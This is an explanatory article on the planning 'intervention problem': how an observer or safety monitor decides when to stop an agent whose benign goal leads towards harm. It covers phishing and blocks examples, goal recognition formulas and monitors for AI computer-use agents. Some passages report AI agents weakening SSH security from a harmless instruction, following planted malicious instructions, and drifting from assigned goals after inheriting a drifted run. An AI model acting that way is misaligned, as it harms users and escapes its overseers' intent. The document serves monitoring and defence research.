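# Choosing where to intervene when an agent with a benign goal may turn to a harmful plan

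## What is the intervention problem?

The intervention problem is how to decide, at each step someone takes towards a harmless goal, whether to allow their next action or step in because their plan may lead to harm. It comes from automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how to compute sequences of actions. Developers of safety monitors for AI agents (language models that act through browsers, files and other software) now face much the same problem.

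Suppose a person gets an email that seems to come from their bank and asks them to confirm some account details. They follow the link and type their password into the page that appears. The page belongs to an attacker, who now has the password. *Helping Humans and Agents Avoid Undesirable Consequences with Models of Intervention* (Weerawardhana, 2021), a doctoral dissertation, uses phishing as a main case because the attacker cannot complete the theft alone. The victim has to follow a link, which is usually harmless.

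The person here is the *agent*, and a security program watching what they do is the *observer*. The actions the observer has seen so far (opening the mailbox, opening the message) form the *prefix*. A *suffix* is any continuation from there to a goal or a harmful state. In one suffix, the person follows the link to the fake page. In another, they type the bank's own address into the browser and sort the matter out there. The *desirable goal*, written d, is to have dealt with the message, and the *undesirable state*, written u, is the attacker having the password. Both suffixes follow the same prefix and reach d, but only the first also reaches u. An observer could prevent every such theft by forbidding email altogether, which Weerawardhana rightly calls untenable.

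### States, actions and plans

Much of the formal work on this problem describes the agent's world in STRIPS, a notation that goes back to a planning program by Fikes and Nilsson (1971), in *STRIPS*. A state is a set of facts, and any fact missing from the set counts as false. An action *a* consists of three sets of facts: its preconditions Pre(*a*), which must all hold before the agent can perform it, the facts Add(*a*) that it makes true, and the facts Del(*a*) that it makes false. Performing *a* in a state *s* that contains all its preconditions gives the new state

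γ(*s*, *a*) = (*s* − Del(*a*)) ∪ Add(*a*).

A plan is a sequence of actions that turns the initial state into one containing every goal fact. The basic model assumes that each action has exactly one outcome, actions take no time, and nothing changes unless somebody acts.

Two steps of the phishing case look like this in a simplified encoding:

| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
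| follow-link | message-open, link-leads-to-fake-page | fake-page-open | message-open |
| type-password | fake-page-open | message-dealt-with, attacker-has-password | nothing |

The person starts in the state {message-open, link-leads-to-fake-page}. Following the link replaces message-open with fake-page-open, which is the precondition for typing the password. Typing it adds both d = {message-dealt-with}, which the person wanted, and u = {attacker-has-password}. As far as the person can tell, they have dealt with the message. No action in the encoding deletes attacker-has-password.

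A realistic encoding is much larger. Weerawardhana's model of home computer security has 45 actions and 55 predicates (templates for facts). Its action for opening an email attachment requires, among other things, a running browser, a logged-on user and an open message with that file attached.

The person and the observer also work from different models. The person's version of type-password lacks the second added fact. *Models of Intervention* (Weerawardhana, Whitley and Roberts, 2022) formalizes this difference by giving each party its own set of facts and actions. Only the observer's model covers everything the agent and any hostile party can do.

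### The formal definition

Weerawardhana and colleagues define an intervention problem as a tuple

*I* = (*D*, d, u, *H*, *o*ᵢ, *X*).

*D* is the planning domain: the facts, the actions and the initial state. *H* is the prefix, the history of actions that the observer has already allowed. *o*ᵢ is the action that the agent proposes next, and *X* is a set of suffixes that a planner projects from that point, some leading to u and some to both u and d. The function intervene(*I*) returns Yes or No, and the observer computes it at every step before the proposed action takes effect. The action is added to *H* and the state advances only if the result is No.

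The intervention problem differs from goal recognition, which infers an agent's goal from its actions so far. The person in the phishing case is not trying to reach u, so correctly inferring their goal gives no warning. Offline goal recognition may also use the whole sequence of actions, which is only complete after the password has been stolen.

The definition specifies the observer's inputs and outputs, but it is less clear when Yes is the right answer. Weerawardhana and colleagues offer two tests, which can give different answers. In one passage, the observer must flag any action that makes it impossible for the agent to avoid u. In another, it rejects the proposed action if *X* contains an unsafe suffix, roughly one in which some action brings about u or belongs to a sequence that does. The first test lets the phishing victim get as far as the password box, because until then they can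 still close the page. The second, taken literally, flags opening the mailbox once it contains a phishing message, because some suffix from there ends in u. Nobody would want security software to do either. In their experiments, the researchers instead trained a classifier on steps labelled Yes or No, so the right answer depends in good part on how those steps were labelled.

### Three routes from a benign goal to harm

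In the simplest case, an agent follows a harmful plan because it does not know the plan is harmful. Weerawardhana and colleagues give the example of an agent crossing a grid from cell W1 to cell Z3, with a pit in cell Y3 that it cannot see. Two of the three equally short routes run through the pit. The observer has an easy task in this example because it sees every action, knows both d and u, and can assume that the agent does not intend to reach u.

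(The grid also exposes a wrinkle in the notation. The paper writes u ∪ d for the case where reaching the goal brings about the harm as a side effect. Read strictly, that is a single state containing both sets of facts, and an agent cannot stand in Y3 and Z3 at once. The example works only if u counts as reached when the agent passes through it. A permanent fact such as has-fallen-in would repair this, and attacker-has-password already does the same job in the phishing case.)

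AI agents can also turn from a benign goal to a harmful plan. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies computer-use agents, which operate a computer through its screen interface. One agent was asked to set up a restricted account by editing the configuration of SSH, the standard program for remote login. It switched on password login for the whole machine, weakening the security it was supposed to tighten. Nobody had attacked it, and the instruction was harmless. Jones and colleagues separate such cases from slips, like clicking Delete when the agent meant to click Save, because the agent deliberately carries out a harmful step that it has mistaken for part of the task. By repeatedly rewording benign instructions, they drew harmful behaviour from Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model from 2025, in up to 72.5% of their starting scenarios on operating-system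 tasks. This figure measures how easily a determined search finds these failures, which the team describes as rare in natural use.

An observer of such an agent, usually called a monitor, is not given u. In *When Actions Go Off-Task*, Ning, Jones and colleagues (2026) argue that no one can list every problematic behaviour in advance. Their monitor receives the user's instruction, the history, the current screen and the proposed action. It checks whether the action serves the user's instruction and no one else's, whether it avoids unauthorised consequences, and whether it could reasonably contribute to the task, even in a clumsy or roundabout way.

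On the second route, someone else sets a trap. In a model by Weerawardhana and colleagues, an agent is stacking lettered blocks to spell CUP when a competitor puts T, a block the agent cannot see, on top of P. The agent carries on stacking and spells CUT. The observer knows what both parties want and sees both of them move, so it can stop the competitor's move before the agent makes a mistake. Phishing is harder for the observer. In the dissertation's security model, the observer knows several undesirable states but not what the person is trying to do. It never sees the attacker act, only the email that arrives afterwards, and its record of the person's own actions has gaps and irrelevant entries.

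A trap can also be in the agent's environment, while the agent's action looks correct. In *Before Acting, Change the State*, Yang, Cheng and Xie (2026) describe a shopping agent that proceeds to checkout, as its user asked, after the website has quietly added a warranty to the basket. Their monitor has access to the request, the pages so far and the proposed click, but it has no clean copy of the site for comparison and no label saying that the page is deceptive.

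On the third route, the agent's own aim changes, which the literature on AI agents calls goal drift. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested language models from 2025 or earlier as managers of a simulated stock portfolio. Most kept their assigned goal under direct pressure to abandon it, but several then lost it when they took over from a weaker model that had already drifted. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a milder version in which a temporary subgoal displaces the task, as when an agent assigned to check answers accepts only those beyond all doubt.

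Here the observer knows the agent's original goal and has to work out whether the agent still holds it. In the planning model, Weerawardhana and colleagues assume that the agent never aims at u and that it keeps to its original plan even after the observer has flagged a step. Neither assumption is safe in this case, because an agent whose goal has changed may aim at u or abandon its original plan.

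It is hard to say how often each route occurs in practice. Ning and colleagues had people label 2,264 steps by computer-use agents and found 1,000 that departed from the user's intent. In 562 of these, the agent was following malicious instructions planted in its environment. In 210 it did something harmful on its own, and in 228 it did something merely irrelevant to the task. But these proportions reflect how the team built the collection, because they picked runs in which an attack had succeeded and spliced many of the other deviations into normal runs.

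### What an intervention can be

After deciding to intervene, the observer still has to choose what to do. Weerawardhana treats this choice as a separate problem, called recovery. The options differ a lot in how much control they take away from the agent.

The mildest intervention is to inform. The observer tells the person that the page does not belong to their bank, but they can still type the password. The observer can also ask a question, which pauses the task until somebody answers. *StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for AI agents that chooses at each step whether to continue, ask for clarification or stop the action.

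Redirecting lets the task continue on a different course. Ning and colleagues' monitor tells the agent what is wrong with a proposed action and asks for another, until one passes or the retries run out. Yang and colleagues' system changes the agent's situation rather than its plan, by taking the warranty out of the basket and then handing back control for the checkout. On one set of tasks with a single deceptive element each, the share that the agent completed without falling for the deception rose from 60.2% to 85.2%. The observer may also act in the agent's place. *A New Model of Plan Recognition (2013)* represents an intervention as an action that the system performs on the user's behalf, and removes the link between that action and what the user was doing before.

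Blocking stops one action but leaves the agent free to try others. Weerawardhana considers it sensible in computer security, because a completed attack can be hard to undo and the victim may not notice it until much later. Blocking is less helpful to someone learning a new program, because they still don't know what to do next. Shutting the agent down ends the episode, so the agent can't reach d unless someone starts again.

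### Too early and too late

An observer can be wrong about *whether* a course of action is dangerous. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes over-defence, which blocks benign actions, from under-defence, which lets unsafe ones through. To train a monitor against both, it generates safe and unsafe runs that are identical until the risky step, so the monitor cannot rely on a general impression that the situation looks suspicious. Over-defence can sharply reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, a defence called VIGIL cut the rate of deceptive outcomes in one set of shopping tasks from 37.5% to 9.5%, but it also cut the share of tasks that the agent completed from 47.6% to 10.2%.

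An observer can also recognize the danger correctly but act at the wrong time. Gu and colleagues describe an agent that handles personal data for a report it has permission to write. A monitor that reacts to the data in the first two steps blocks the report. Weerawardhana lists other problems with acting too early: effort wasted on false alarms (interventions where no harm would have followed), warnings that people learn to ignore, and clues that help an attacker prepare the next attempt. Also, if the observer stops the person at the link, nobody finds out whether they would have spotted the false address themselves.

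Acting too late incurs a single loss, u. Gu and colleagues call the latest step at which an intervention still averts the harm the *last preventable step*. In the phishing case, that step is typing the password. How long to wait within that limit depends on the loss from each error and on the form of the intervention. A block can come just before the person submits the password, but a question has to come sooner because someone needs time to answer it.

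## What do the actions seen so far reveal about the goal?

To act before the last preventable step, an observer needs an early idea of where the agent is heading. Goal recognition ranks a list of goals the agent might have by how well each explains the prefix of actions seen so far. If the harmful state u is on the list, the observer can intervene whenever u ranks first. This policy is sensible for an agent that wants u, but much less so for one that reaches u by accident.

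### Recognizing a goal by planning for it

Early recognizers matched the agent's actions against a hand-written library of plans. *Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009) replaces the library with a STRIPS model of the world and a planner, which works out what an agent with each goal would do. The method keeps a goal if at least one optimal plan for it contains the observed actions in order, possibly with other actions in between. In the paper's example, an agent starts in room A and may be going to room C, I or K. The observer sees it move from A to B and later from F to G. Some shortest routes to I and K contain both moves, but no shortest route to C does, so the method rules out C.

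One wasteful step can defeat this filter, because the agent's actions may then fit no cheapest plan for any goal. A year later, Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, gave the example of an agent that wanders across an 11-by-11 grid. The filter rules out all six possible destinations, including the one the agent eventually reaches. Their revised method gives every goal a probability instead. For each goal G, a planner computes two costs:

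- c(G, O), the cost of the cheapest plan for G that contains the observed actions O in order
- c(G, ¬O), the cost of the cheapest plan for G that does not.

An ordinary planner can do this after a small change to the model. Each observed action gets an extra effect that makes a marker fact true, but only if the previous observed action's marker is already true. The last marker is then true exactly when the plan contains the whole observed sequence. The planner solves for G twice, once requiring that marker to be true and once requiring it to be false.

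The difference between the two costs,

Δ(G) = c(G, O) − c(G, ¬O),

measures how far an agent with goal G would have to go out of its way to do what this agent did. A logistic function turns it into a likelihood:

P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + e^(βΔ(G))).

The constant β is positive and sets how strongly the agent prefers cheap plans. When Δ is zero the likelihood is ½, and it falls towards zero as the detour grows. Bayes' rule then combines the likelihood with a prior P(G), the probability of the goal before the agent has done anything:

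P(G | O) = P(O | G) P(G) / Σ P(O | G′) P(G′),

where the sum runs over all the goals on the list. In the wandering example, after six steps Δ is about 3.2 for destination A and 0.8 for destination C, so C ranks higher. After eleven steps only E, the true destination, is still likely.

Ramírez and Geffner tested the method on six planning domains. In one, the program had to guess which of 20 words an agent was spelling with blocks. With an optimal planner, the true word always ranked first or tied for first, but when the program saw only 10% of the actions, it tied with five other words on average. The computation took about 20 minutes. A greedy planner took 53 seconds, but it missed the true word every time when the program saw 10% of the actions.

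The researchers sampled the visible actions from the whole plan, so the 10% could include the final step. An observer deciding whether to intervene, however, has seen every action up to that point and none after it. Much of the later work on goal recognition also samples actions from the whole plan, so its results for "10% observed" measure how well a recognizer handles missing actions, not how early it can identify the goal.

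### CUP or CUT

In the blocks example from the previous section, the agent wants to spell CUP (d) and a competitor wants the tower to spell CUT (u). Weerawardhana and colleagues give the cost differences after each move. With equal priors and β = 1, they lead to these posteriors:

| Latest move | Δ(u) | Δ(d) | Posterior for u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent picks up U | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Competitor picks up T | 4 | 2 | 0.13 |
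| Competitor stacks T on P | 4 | 6 | 0.88 |
| Agent stacks U on T | 4 | 12 | above 0.99 |

The costs after the third move make sense if a single hand moves all the blocks. Spelling either word from scratch takes four actions. A plan for CUT that includes the three observed moves takes eight, because the hand must put U down to pick up T and then come back for U. A plan for CUP takes ten, because T also has to come off P again. The differences are therefore 8 − 4 = 4 for u and 10 − 4 = 6 for d, and the likelihoods are

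P(O | u) = 1 / (1 + e⁴) ≈ 0.0180 and P(O | d) = 1 / (1 + e⁶) ≈ 0.0025.

The equal priors cancel, leaving 0.0180 / (0.0180 + 0.0025) ≈ 0.88. Both likelihoods are small because the three moves are a clumsy way to start either word, but the result depends only on their ratio.

In the second row of the table, however, the competitor's first move lowers the posterior for u from 0.50 to 0.13. This is because a plan for CUP can put U on P and then lift T out of the way, which needs two extra actions, whereas a plan for CUT needs four. The observer therefore gets no warning until the competitor moves T onto P. According to Weerawardhana and colleagues, the agent can no longer avoid spelling CUT after that move, so the warning is useful only if the observer scores the move while it is still a proposal.

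The posterior of 0.88 also depends on β. If β is 0.1, the same moves give 0.53. The ranking is unchanged, but an observer that intervenes above 0.8 would block the competitor at 0.88 but not at 0.53. Ramírez and Geffner require only that β be positive, so someone has to choose it or estimate it from the agent's behavior.

### The pit

The method fails completely on the grid. Suppose the walker, heading from W1 to Z3, goes through X1, Y1 and Y2 and then into the unseen pit at Y3. The cheapest route to the pit costs 4 and the cheapest route to Z3 costs 5. After each of the four steps, Weerawardhana and colleagues get

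Δ(u) = 4 − 4 = 0 and Δ(d) = 5 − 5 = 0.

(The paper's printed table labels both rows u, but the row with the fives is for d.) Both likelihoods are ½ throughout, so the posteriors stay equal to the priors, and an observer that starts undecided is still undecided when the walker falls in.

The shared prefix causes the tie. Every step towards the pit is also on a shortest route to Z3, the one through the pit, so complying with the observations adds no steps under either goal. Not complying adds none either, because other routes of the same length leave out the observed steps. The two goals differ by one step, from Y3 to Z3, but that step adds 1 to both costs for d, so the subtraction removes it.

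This is partly an artefact of the formula. Ramírez and Geffner acknowledge that it compares only the best plan of each kind and does not add up plans of equal cost. The formula therefore gives O a probability of one half even when only one of a goal's four equal-cost plans contains it. *Cost-Based Goal Recognition Meets Deep Learning* (2019) describes a method by Sohrabi, Riabov and Udrea that instead generates many plans for each goal and sums their probabilities.

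Counting plans breaks the tie on the grid. Suppose that the walker may take any shortest route across four open columns and three rows, not just the three drawn in the example, and that all are equally likely. Three of the six routes to the pit begin with the step to X1, as do six of the ten routes to Z3, so the likelihoods are 0.5 for u and 0.6 for d. With equal priors, the posterior for u is 0.45 after the first step, 0.36 after the second, 0.45 after the third and 0.63 after the step into the pit. The better recognizer is correct to give Z3 the higher probability during the first three steps, because Z3 is the walker's goal. Its answer changes only once the walker is in the pit, when it is too late to help the observer. Before that step, the observer could apply it to its own model of the grid and see that the walker would end up in Y3, the pit.

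### Libraries, mirroring and landmarks

Other recognizers are faster or use evidence that the cost formula leaves out. The oldest use plan libraries. In *A New Model of Plan Recognition*, Goldman, Geib and Miller describe a space station where an operator who wants more power opens a panel and starts a generator. An operator who wants more oxygen takes the same two steps and then starts the oxygen generator. After the first two steps, the longer the oxygen generator stays off, the more likely the operator wanted power.

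Goldman, Geib and Miller's model represents this with a set of pending actions, which are those whose earlier steps are complete. The operator picks one of them at random. Suppose the operator is also adjusting the temperature and checks the thermometer after starting the generator. If they wanted oxygen, two actions were pending, so the check had a probability of ½. If they wanted power, the check was the only pending action, so its probability was 1. Even odds therefore become two to one in favour of power. The cost formula doesn't account for this evidence because it allows for unseen actions between the observed ones. The model's priors also depend on events, so a drop in the oxygen level makes the oxygen goal more likely.

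Plan libraries can be very fast and accurate, but writing them takes a lot of labour and expert knowledge, as Pereira (2020) points out in *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models*. They also contain only the plans that someone thought of, which is a serious limitation when the danger is a mistake. *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* (2026) keeps the library's breakdown of tasks into smaller tasks but uses a planner to find a way of carrying out those tasks that includes the observed actions.

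Goal mirroring reduces the cost of planning for an observer that has to update its answer after every action. Ramírez and Geffner's method needs two new plans per goal each time, so 5 goals and 40 actions require 400 calls to the planner. Vered and Kaminka (2017), in *Heuristic Online Goal Recognition in Continuous Domains*, join the prefix to a newly planned suffix and compare the result with an ideal plan from the starting point:

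score(G) = cost of the ideal plan / cost of prefix plus suffix.

A score of 1 means the agent has not gone out of its way. The program needs to compute the ideal plan only once per goal, so the same case takes at most 205 calls. It can skip replanning when a new observation lies closest to the path it already predicts for the leading goal. It can also drop a goal when the agent turns too far away from it, but this is risky because the program never restores a goal dropped by mistake, even if the agent reaches it. A program that never replans makes only five calls, but it can mistake an agent on a different, equally short route for one that has strayed.

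Mirroring also works with ordinary robot motion planners, which cannot search for a path that departs from part of an earlier one. It does not help with the pit, though, because u and d have equal scores after every step (4/4 and 5/5).

Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi (2019), in *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning*, avoid repeated planning. Their program extracts each goal's landmarks, the conditions that any plan for the goal must meet at some point, once, before processing any observed actions. For example, an agent that stacks block A on block B must at some point be holding A while B is clear. The simpler of their two scores is the fraction of a goal's landmarks that the agent has already achieved. The other gives more weight to landmarks that few candidate goals share, since a landmark common to every goal cannot help to tell them apart.

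Pereira and colleagues report accuracy comparable to planner-based methods, and often higher, in much less time. Gusmão, Oren and colleagues found in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) that the landmark method took about three seconds per problem across four domains. Its answer included the true goal in 45% of problems when a tenth of the actions were visible and in 99% when all of them were. On the open grid, however, the only cells every route must include are the start and the destination, so the landmark score is ½ for both goals until the walker steps into the pit.

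### Agents that plan badly

All these methods compare the agent with some idea of how a competent agent would behave. Benchmarks can make that comparison look easier than it is, because planning programs generated the behaviour in them. In *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation*, Abdelwahed, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2026) produced five different plans for each goal, all of them reasonable ways to reach it, and ran the landmark recognizer on each. In one blocks problem with half of the actions hidden, it identified the goal from only one of the five plans. The team also measured precision, the share of named goals that were correct, across the benchmark, giving credit only if the recognizer succeeded on all five plans. Precision was 93% with every action visible, 54% with half of them and 13% with a tenth.

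People also have habits that cost-based methods treat as noise. Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky (2026), in *GRAIL*, describe someone who leaves home either for work or for a grocery store, and who always walks to the store through a park to the north. If they set off east one day, both destinations are still equally likely judging by distance, but their habits suggest work. GRAIL learns a separate pattern of behaviour for each goal from recorded examples and picks the goal whose pattern best matches the new path. In a small grid world with such biased walkers, it was almost always right. A recognizer trained to expect efficient behaviour had an F₁ score between 0.3 and 0.5 out of 1, where F₁ combines precision with the share of true cases found. When the agents wasted moves instead, GRAIL's advantage was smaller, at 0.1 to 0.3.

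GRAIL needs examples of agents pursuing every goal on the list. This is a problem for u, because the walkers who have fallen into the pit were all going somewhere else. If the observer labels their paths as examples of u, it learns what accidents look like, which is useful but is not goal recognition.

Language models have general knowledge of what people tend to do, which may help them interpret imperfect behaviour but may also lead them to neglect the observed actions. Gusmão and colleagues gave four models the planning domain, the candidate goals and the observed actions, without any worked examples. With a tenth of the actions visible, GPT-5.4, OpenAI's frontier model at the time, included the true goal among its top-ranked answers in 47% of problems, slightly more often than the landmark method, but it named 4.6 goals on average, against 1.3 for the landmark method. With all the actions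 visible, it reached 79%. The older GPT-4o gained almost nothing from the extra evidence, scoring 44% with a tenth of the actions visible, 32% with three tenths and 45% with all of them. The team attributes this to reliance on prior knowledge about which goals are likely. Such reliance is a problem when deciding whether to intervene, because someone about to type their password into a fake page is doing what people ordinarily do.

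### A harm that nobody is aiming at

Even with a better model of behaviour, the observer must still supply the list of goals and their priors. A recognizer divides all of the probability among the goals on its list, even if the true goal is missing. If the observer lists only undesirable states, because it knows nothing else about what the person might want, the posteriors of those states add up to 1 even while the person is reading the news. *What's the Context?* (Masters and Vered, 2021) surveys many other such assumptions, including whether the agent knows that someone is watching and whether it is cooperative or adversarial.

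Ramírez and Geffner also assume that the agent and the observer both have complete information about the initial state, but the walker who cannot see the pit and the phishing victim lack it. An observer could plan with the agent's own, incomplete model, which should predict the agent's actions better. But in the phishing example, that model has no fact such as attacker-has-password, so the list of goals cannot include u.

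If the observer does put u on the list, it needs a prior for u. Weerawardhana and colleagues argue that this prior should be close to zero for the agent, who does not intend u, and close to one for a competitor who does. The prior can easily outweigh the evidence. In the blocks example, a prior of 0.01 for u cuts the posterior after the third move from 0.88 to 0.07. On the grid, the posterior is 0.02 as the walker steps into the pit, even with the route-counting likelihoods. These low posteriors are correct as estimates of what the agent wants.

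Artificially raising the prior on u helps a little. When Weerawardhana and colleagues applied the cost-based method to people solving a sliding-vehicle puzzle, making u twice as likely as d raised the F-score from 0.61 to 0.65. They note that this prior contradicts their assumption that people want to avoid u. The higher prior reflects how often people *end up* in u, which is what an observer needs to know. The method can't represent that frequency separately, because it treats every state on the list as a possible goal.

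This objection does not apply to an agent that does want the harm. One of Ramírez and Geffner's test domains concerned a hacker who might break into servers, vandalize them or steal data. With half of the hacker's actions visible, the program always ranked the true combination of attacks first, with no ties, and the greedy planner took less than five seconds. The same reasoning could help with a competitor who sets a trap, or with an AI agent whose goal has drifted towards something harmful, provided that the observer has listed the new goal as a possibility.

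The observer could correctly identify the goal of the walker or the phishing victim at every step, and the harm would still happen. But knowing d lets the observer plan ahead from the agent's current state and check which paths to d also pass through u.

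## How can a plan for a benign goal be recognised as dangerous?

An observer that plans ahead identifies which of the agent's possible continuations are unsafe, instead of which goal the agent has. Weerawardhana and colleagues call this *unsafe suffix intervention*. It does not require a prior for u, since a route can pass through the pit even if nobody wants it to.

The observer's planner searches for suffixes that end in u and for suffixes that reach d but bring about u on the way. Any other suffix that reaches d is safe. The observer can easily sort complete suffixes this way if its model is right, but it has to judge one action at a time, and the same action often begins both a safe suffix and an unsafe one. Examples are the walker's step from W1 to X1 and opening the message from the fake bank.

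### Direct and indirect contributors

An action *a* is a *direct contributor* if performing it in the current state *s* produces u, meaning that γ(*s*, *a*) contains every fact in u. Typing the password and the step from Y2 to Y3 are both direct contributors. In a less obvious case from the blocks domain, an agent wants to spell TAD and a competitor wants to spell BAD. Both words need A on top of D, so when the agent stacks A on D, it helps the competitor as much as itself. The direct contributor comes later, when the competitor puts B on A before the agent can put T there.

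An *indirect contributor* belongs to a fixed sequence of actions that together bring about u along with d, although the early ones do no harm by themselves. In the CUP example, the competitor starts the sequence by putting T on P. The agent then puts U on T, picks up C and puts C on U. (Strictly, this tower never satisfies d, because U is on T and not on P, but the agent cannot see T and so believes that it has succeeded.) Weerawardhana adds that the observer must treat every later move in the sequence as unsafe too, since the agent will keep stacking.

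A suffix is unsafe if it contains a direct contributor or any action from an indirectly contributing sequence. The observer has to stop a direct contributor at once, because the harm occurs as soon as the action is taken. For an indirect contributor, Weerawardhana and colleagues say only that intervention "may still be an appropriate decision". Their definition covers both agents that can no longer leave the sequence, like the one spelling CUP, and agents that still can, like the phishing victim.

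### Building the intervention graph

To find the unsafe suffixes, the observer builds an *intervention graph* of everything that could happen next:

1. Start from the state that the proposed action would produce.
2. For each action whose preconditions hold there, compute the resulting state and draw an edge to it. Leave out waiting, and leave out actions that merely undo the previous one.
3. Do the same from each new state, and end a branch when it reaches d.
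4. Collect the paths that lead from the start to d, including those on which u happens first.

When the agent or a competitor proposes another action, the observer moves the starting point and updates the graph.

Because branches end at d, the graph leaves out any harm that happens after the agent has finished. So for the AI agent that switched on password login for a whole machine, the observer has to define u as the weakened configuration. If u were defined as a break-in, the graph would end before an intruder arrived.

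### Five features

Weerawardhana and colleagues reduce the graph to five numbers. Suppose it yields *n* suffixes, of which *m* reach u and the other *n* − *m* reach d safely. The observer does not know what the agent will do next, so the method treats every available action as equally likely. If *b*ⱼ actions are available at step *j*, a path of *k* steps has the probability

Pr = 1/*b*₁ × 1/*b*₂ × … × 1/*b*ₖ.

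For an unsafe path, the count stops when u first occurs.

| Feature | Formula | If there is no such path |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | R = (1/*m*) Σ Pr, over the unsafe paths | 0 |
| Desirability | D = (1/(*n* − *m*)) Σ Pr, over the safe paths | 0 |
| Distance to u | δ(u) = average number of steps to u, over the unsafe paths | −1 |
| Distance to d | δ(d) = average number of steps to d, over the safe paths | −1 |
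| Active attack landmarks | L = *l* / (number of landmarks of u), where *l* of them are true now | – |

(D here is a number, not the planning domain *D* of the formal definition.)

The paper works through these for TAD and BAD just after the agent picks up A. The graph fragment has six suffixes, one of them unsafe. Three actions are possible next, so each gets a probability of 1/3. The unsafe path has two more steps, and by the end its probability is 1/12. With only one unsafe path,

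R = 1/12 ≈ 0.08.

Three of the five safe paths also have a probability of 1/12 and the other two have 1/24, so

D = (3 × 1/12 + 2 × 1/24) / 5 ≈ 0.07.

The distance to u is 3. The safe paths take 3, 3, 7, 7 and 3 steps, an average of 4.6, which the paper rounds up to 5. Four of the ten landmarks of u are already true, so L = 0.4.

Weerawardhana and colleagues describe R as the probability that the proposed action will lead to u, but the formula averages the probabilities of the unsafe paths instead of adding them. If there were six unsafe paths with a probability of 1/12 each, the agent would have an even chance of reaching u, but R would still be 0.08. D averages the probabilities of the safe paths in the same way. In the example, the safe paths add up to 1/3, so the agent is four times as likely to spell TAD as to reach u, yet R is higher than D.

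The grid shows what the averaging does over several steps. Suppose that the walker always moves closer to Z3 and chooses at random when two such moves are open to it. On the four-by-three grid from the previous section, the formulas give:

| Walker at | R | D | Total chance of the pit | δ(u) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.69 | 4 |
| X1 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 3 |
| Y1 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 2 |
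| Y2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Y3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

R rises at every step, even though the walker's real chance of falling in drops from 0.69 to 0.25 over the first two, because walking along the bottom row leaves fewer routes through Y3. D also rises until the walker is in the pit, because each completed step removes a fraction from every product. Both features therefore mostly measure how few steps are left. That helps an observer that plans to wait until the last moment, but one deciding whether to speak up at X1 would want the total.

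The landmark feature counts only the landmarks that are currently true, so one that was true earlier but is now false no longer counts. In the small phishing encoding, u has four landmarks: message-open, link-leads-to-fake-page, fake-page-open and attacker-has-password. Two of them are true before the person follows the link. Following it makes fake-page-open true and message-open false, so L is 0.5 both before and after the click.

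Records of past behaviour can replace the crude assumption that every next action is equally likely. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor for AI agents that uses recorded runs to estimate the total chance of harm. Experts choose a set of yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a state, and the program counts how often the agent moved from one state to another. For example, the agent turned the stove on in 31 of the 184 recorded moves from the state in which it was in the kitchen and the stove was off, a probability of about 17%. The program also adds a small constant to the count for every possible move, so that it does not treat moves missing from the records as impossible.

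As the agent runs, the monitor computes the probability that the agent will never enter an unsafe state, and intervenes when this falls below a chosen threshold. With household agents, prompting the agent again cut unsafe behaviour by 65%, and the agents still completed 80% of the tasks they completed without a monitor. Halting the agent at the strictest setting cut unsafe behaviour by 94%, but the agents completed fewer tasks than when they were prompted again.

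### Sampling plans when the graph is too large

A graph of every continuation soon becomes too large to manage. With three options at each step, there are 59,049 paths of ten steps. For larger problems, Weerawardhana and colleagues generate 50 plans for u and 50 for d with a *top-k planner*, which returns the *k* best plans instead of just one.

The observer then builds two reference plans by joining the agent's prefix to the best suffix for u and to the best suffix for d, as goal mirroring does. It measures how far each reference plan is from the sampled plans for the same goal. The idea is that an agent on an unsafe course should resemble the unsafe sample more closely than the safe one. There are several ways to measure resemblance:

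- *Action set distance* compares which actions the two plans contain, ignoring their order.
- *Causal link distance* compares the links in each plan, where a link is one action supplying a fact that a later action needs.
- *State sequence distance* compares the states that the plans pass through.
- *Edit distance* measures how much editing would turn one sequence into the other, once for the actions and once for the states.

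For each of the two goals, the observer takes the median of each of the first three measures over the sample, the minimum of each edit distance, and the fewest actions remaining. This gives six numbers per goal, and a landmark score for u brings the total to thirteen.

One step in this procedure looks doubtful, because the stated planning problem requires plans to reach d but doesn't require them to avoid u. On the grid, six of the ten shortest routes to Z3 run through the pit, so a "safe" sample drawn this way could be mostly unsafe. Weerawardhana and colleagues also point out that the planner generated the samples without using the observed actions. They expect the distances to be more accurate if the sampled plans have to include those actions.

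Fifty plans is also a small sample for a large problem. The planner they used, from 2014, was the first of its kind. Abdelwahed and colleagues regard a later one, SymK, as the state of the art for both small and large numbers of plans, so a larger sample may now be feasible.

### The benchmark comparison

None of these features is a decision by itself. Weerawardhana and colleagues trained four standard classifiers to turn them into a Yes or a No for each proposed action:

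- *Naive Bayes* combines the evidence from each feature as if the features were independent.
- A *decision tree* asks a series of threshold questions.
- *Logistic regression* weighs the features in a single sum.
- *Nearest neighbour* copies the label of the most similar training example.

The training data came from 20 problems with up to 100 traces (recorded sequences of actions) each. A selection step discarded features that did not help.

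The researchers adapted four planning domains. In the blocks domain, an agent and a competitor build different words from shared letters. The Blocks-1 problems test for direct contributors, and the Blocks-2 problems test for indirect ones. In Navigator, the agent crosses a grid with traps. EasyIPC adds locked cells, which the agent opens with keys. In Ferry, a boat has to deliver cars without using a compromised port. The test problems differed from the training problems in the number of blocks, the size of the grid and the paths available. There were 60 test problems in three sets, with ten traces per problem, for a total of 600 traces.

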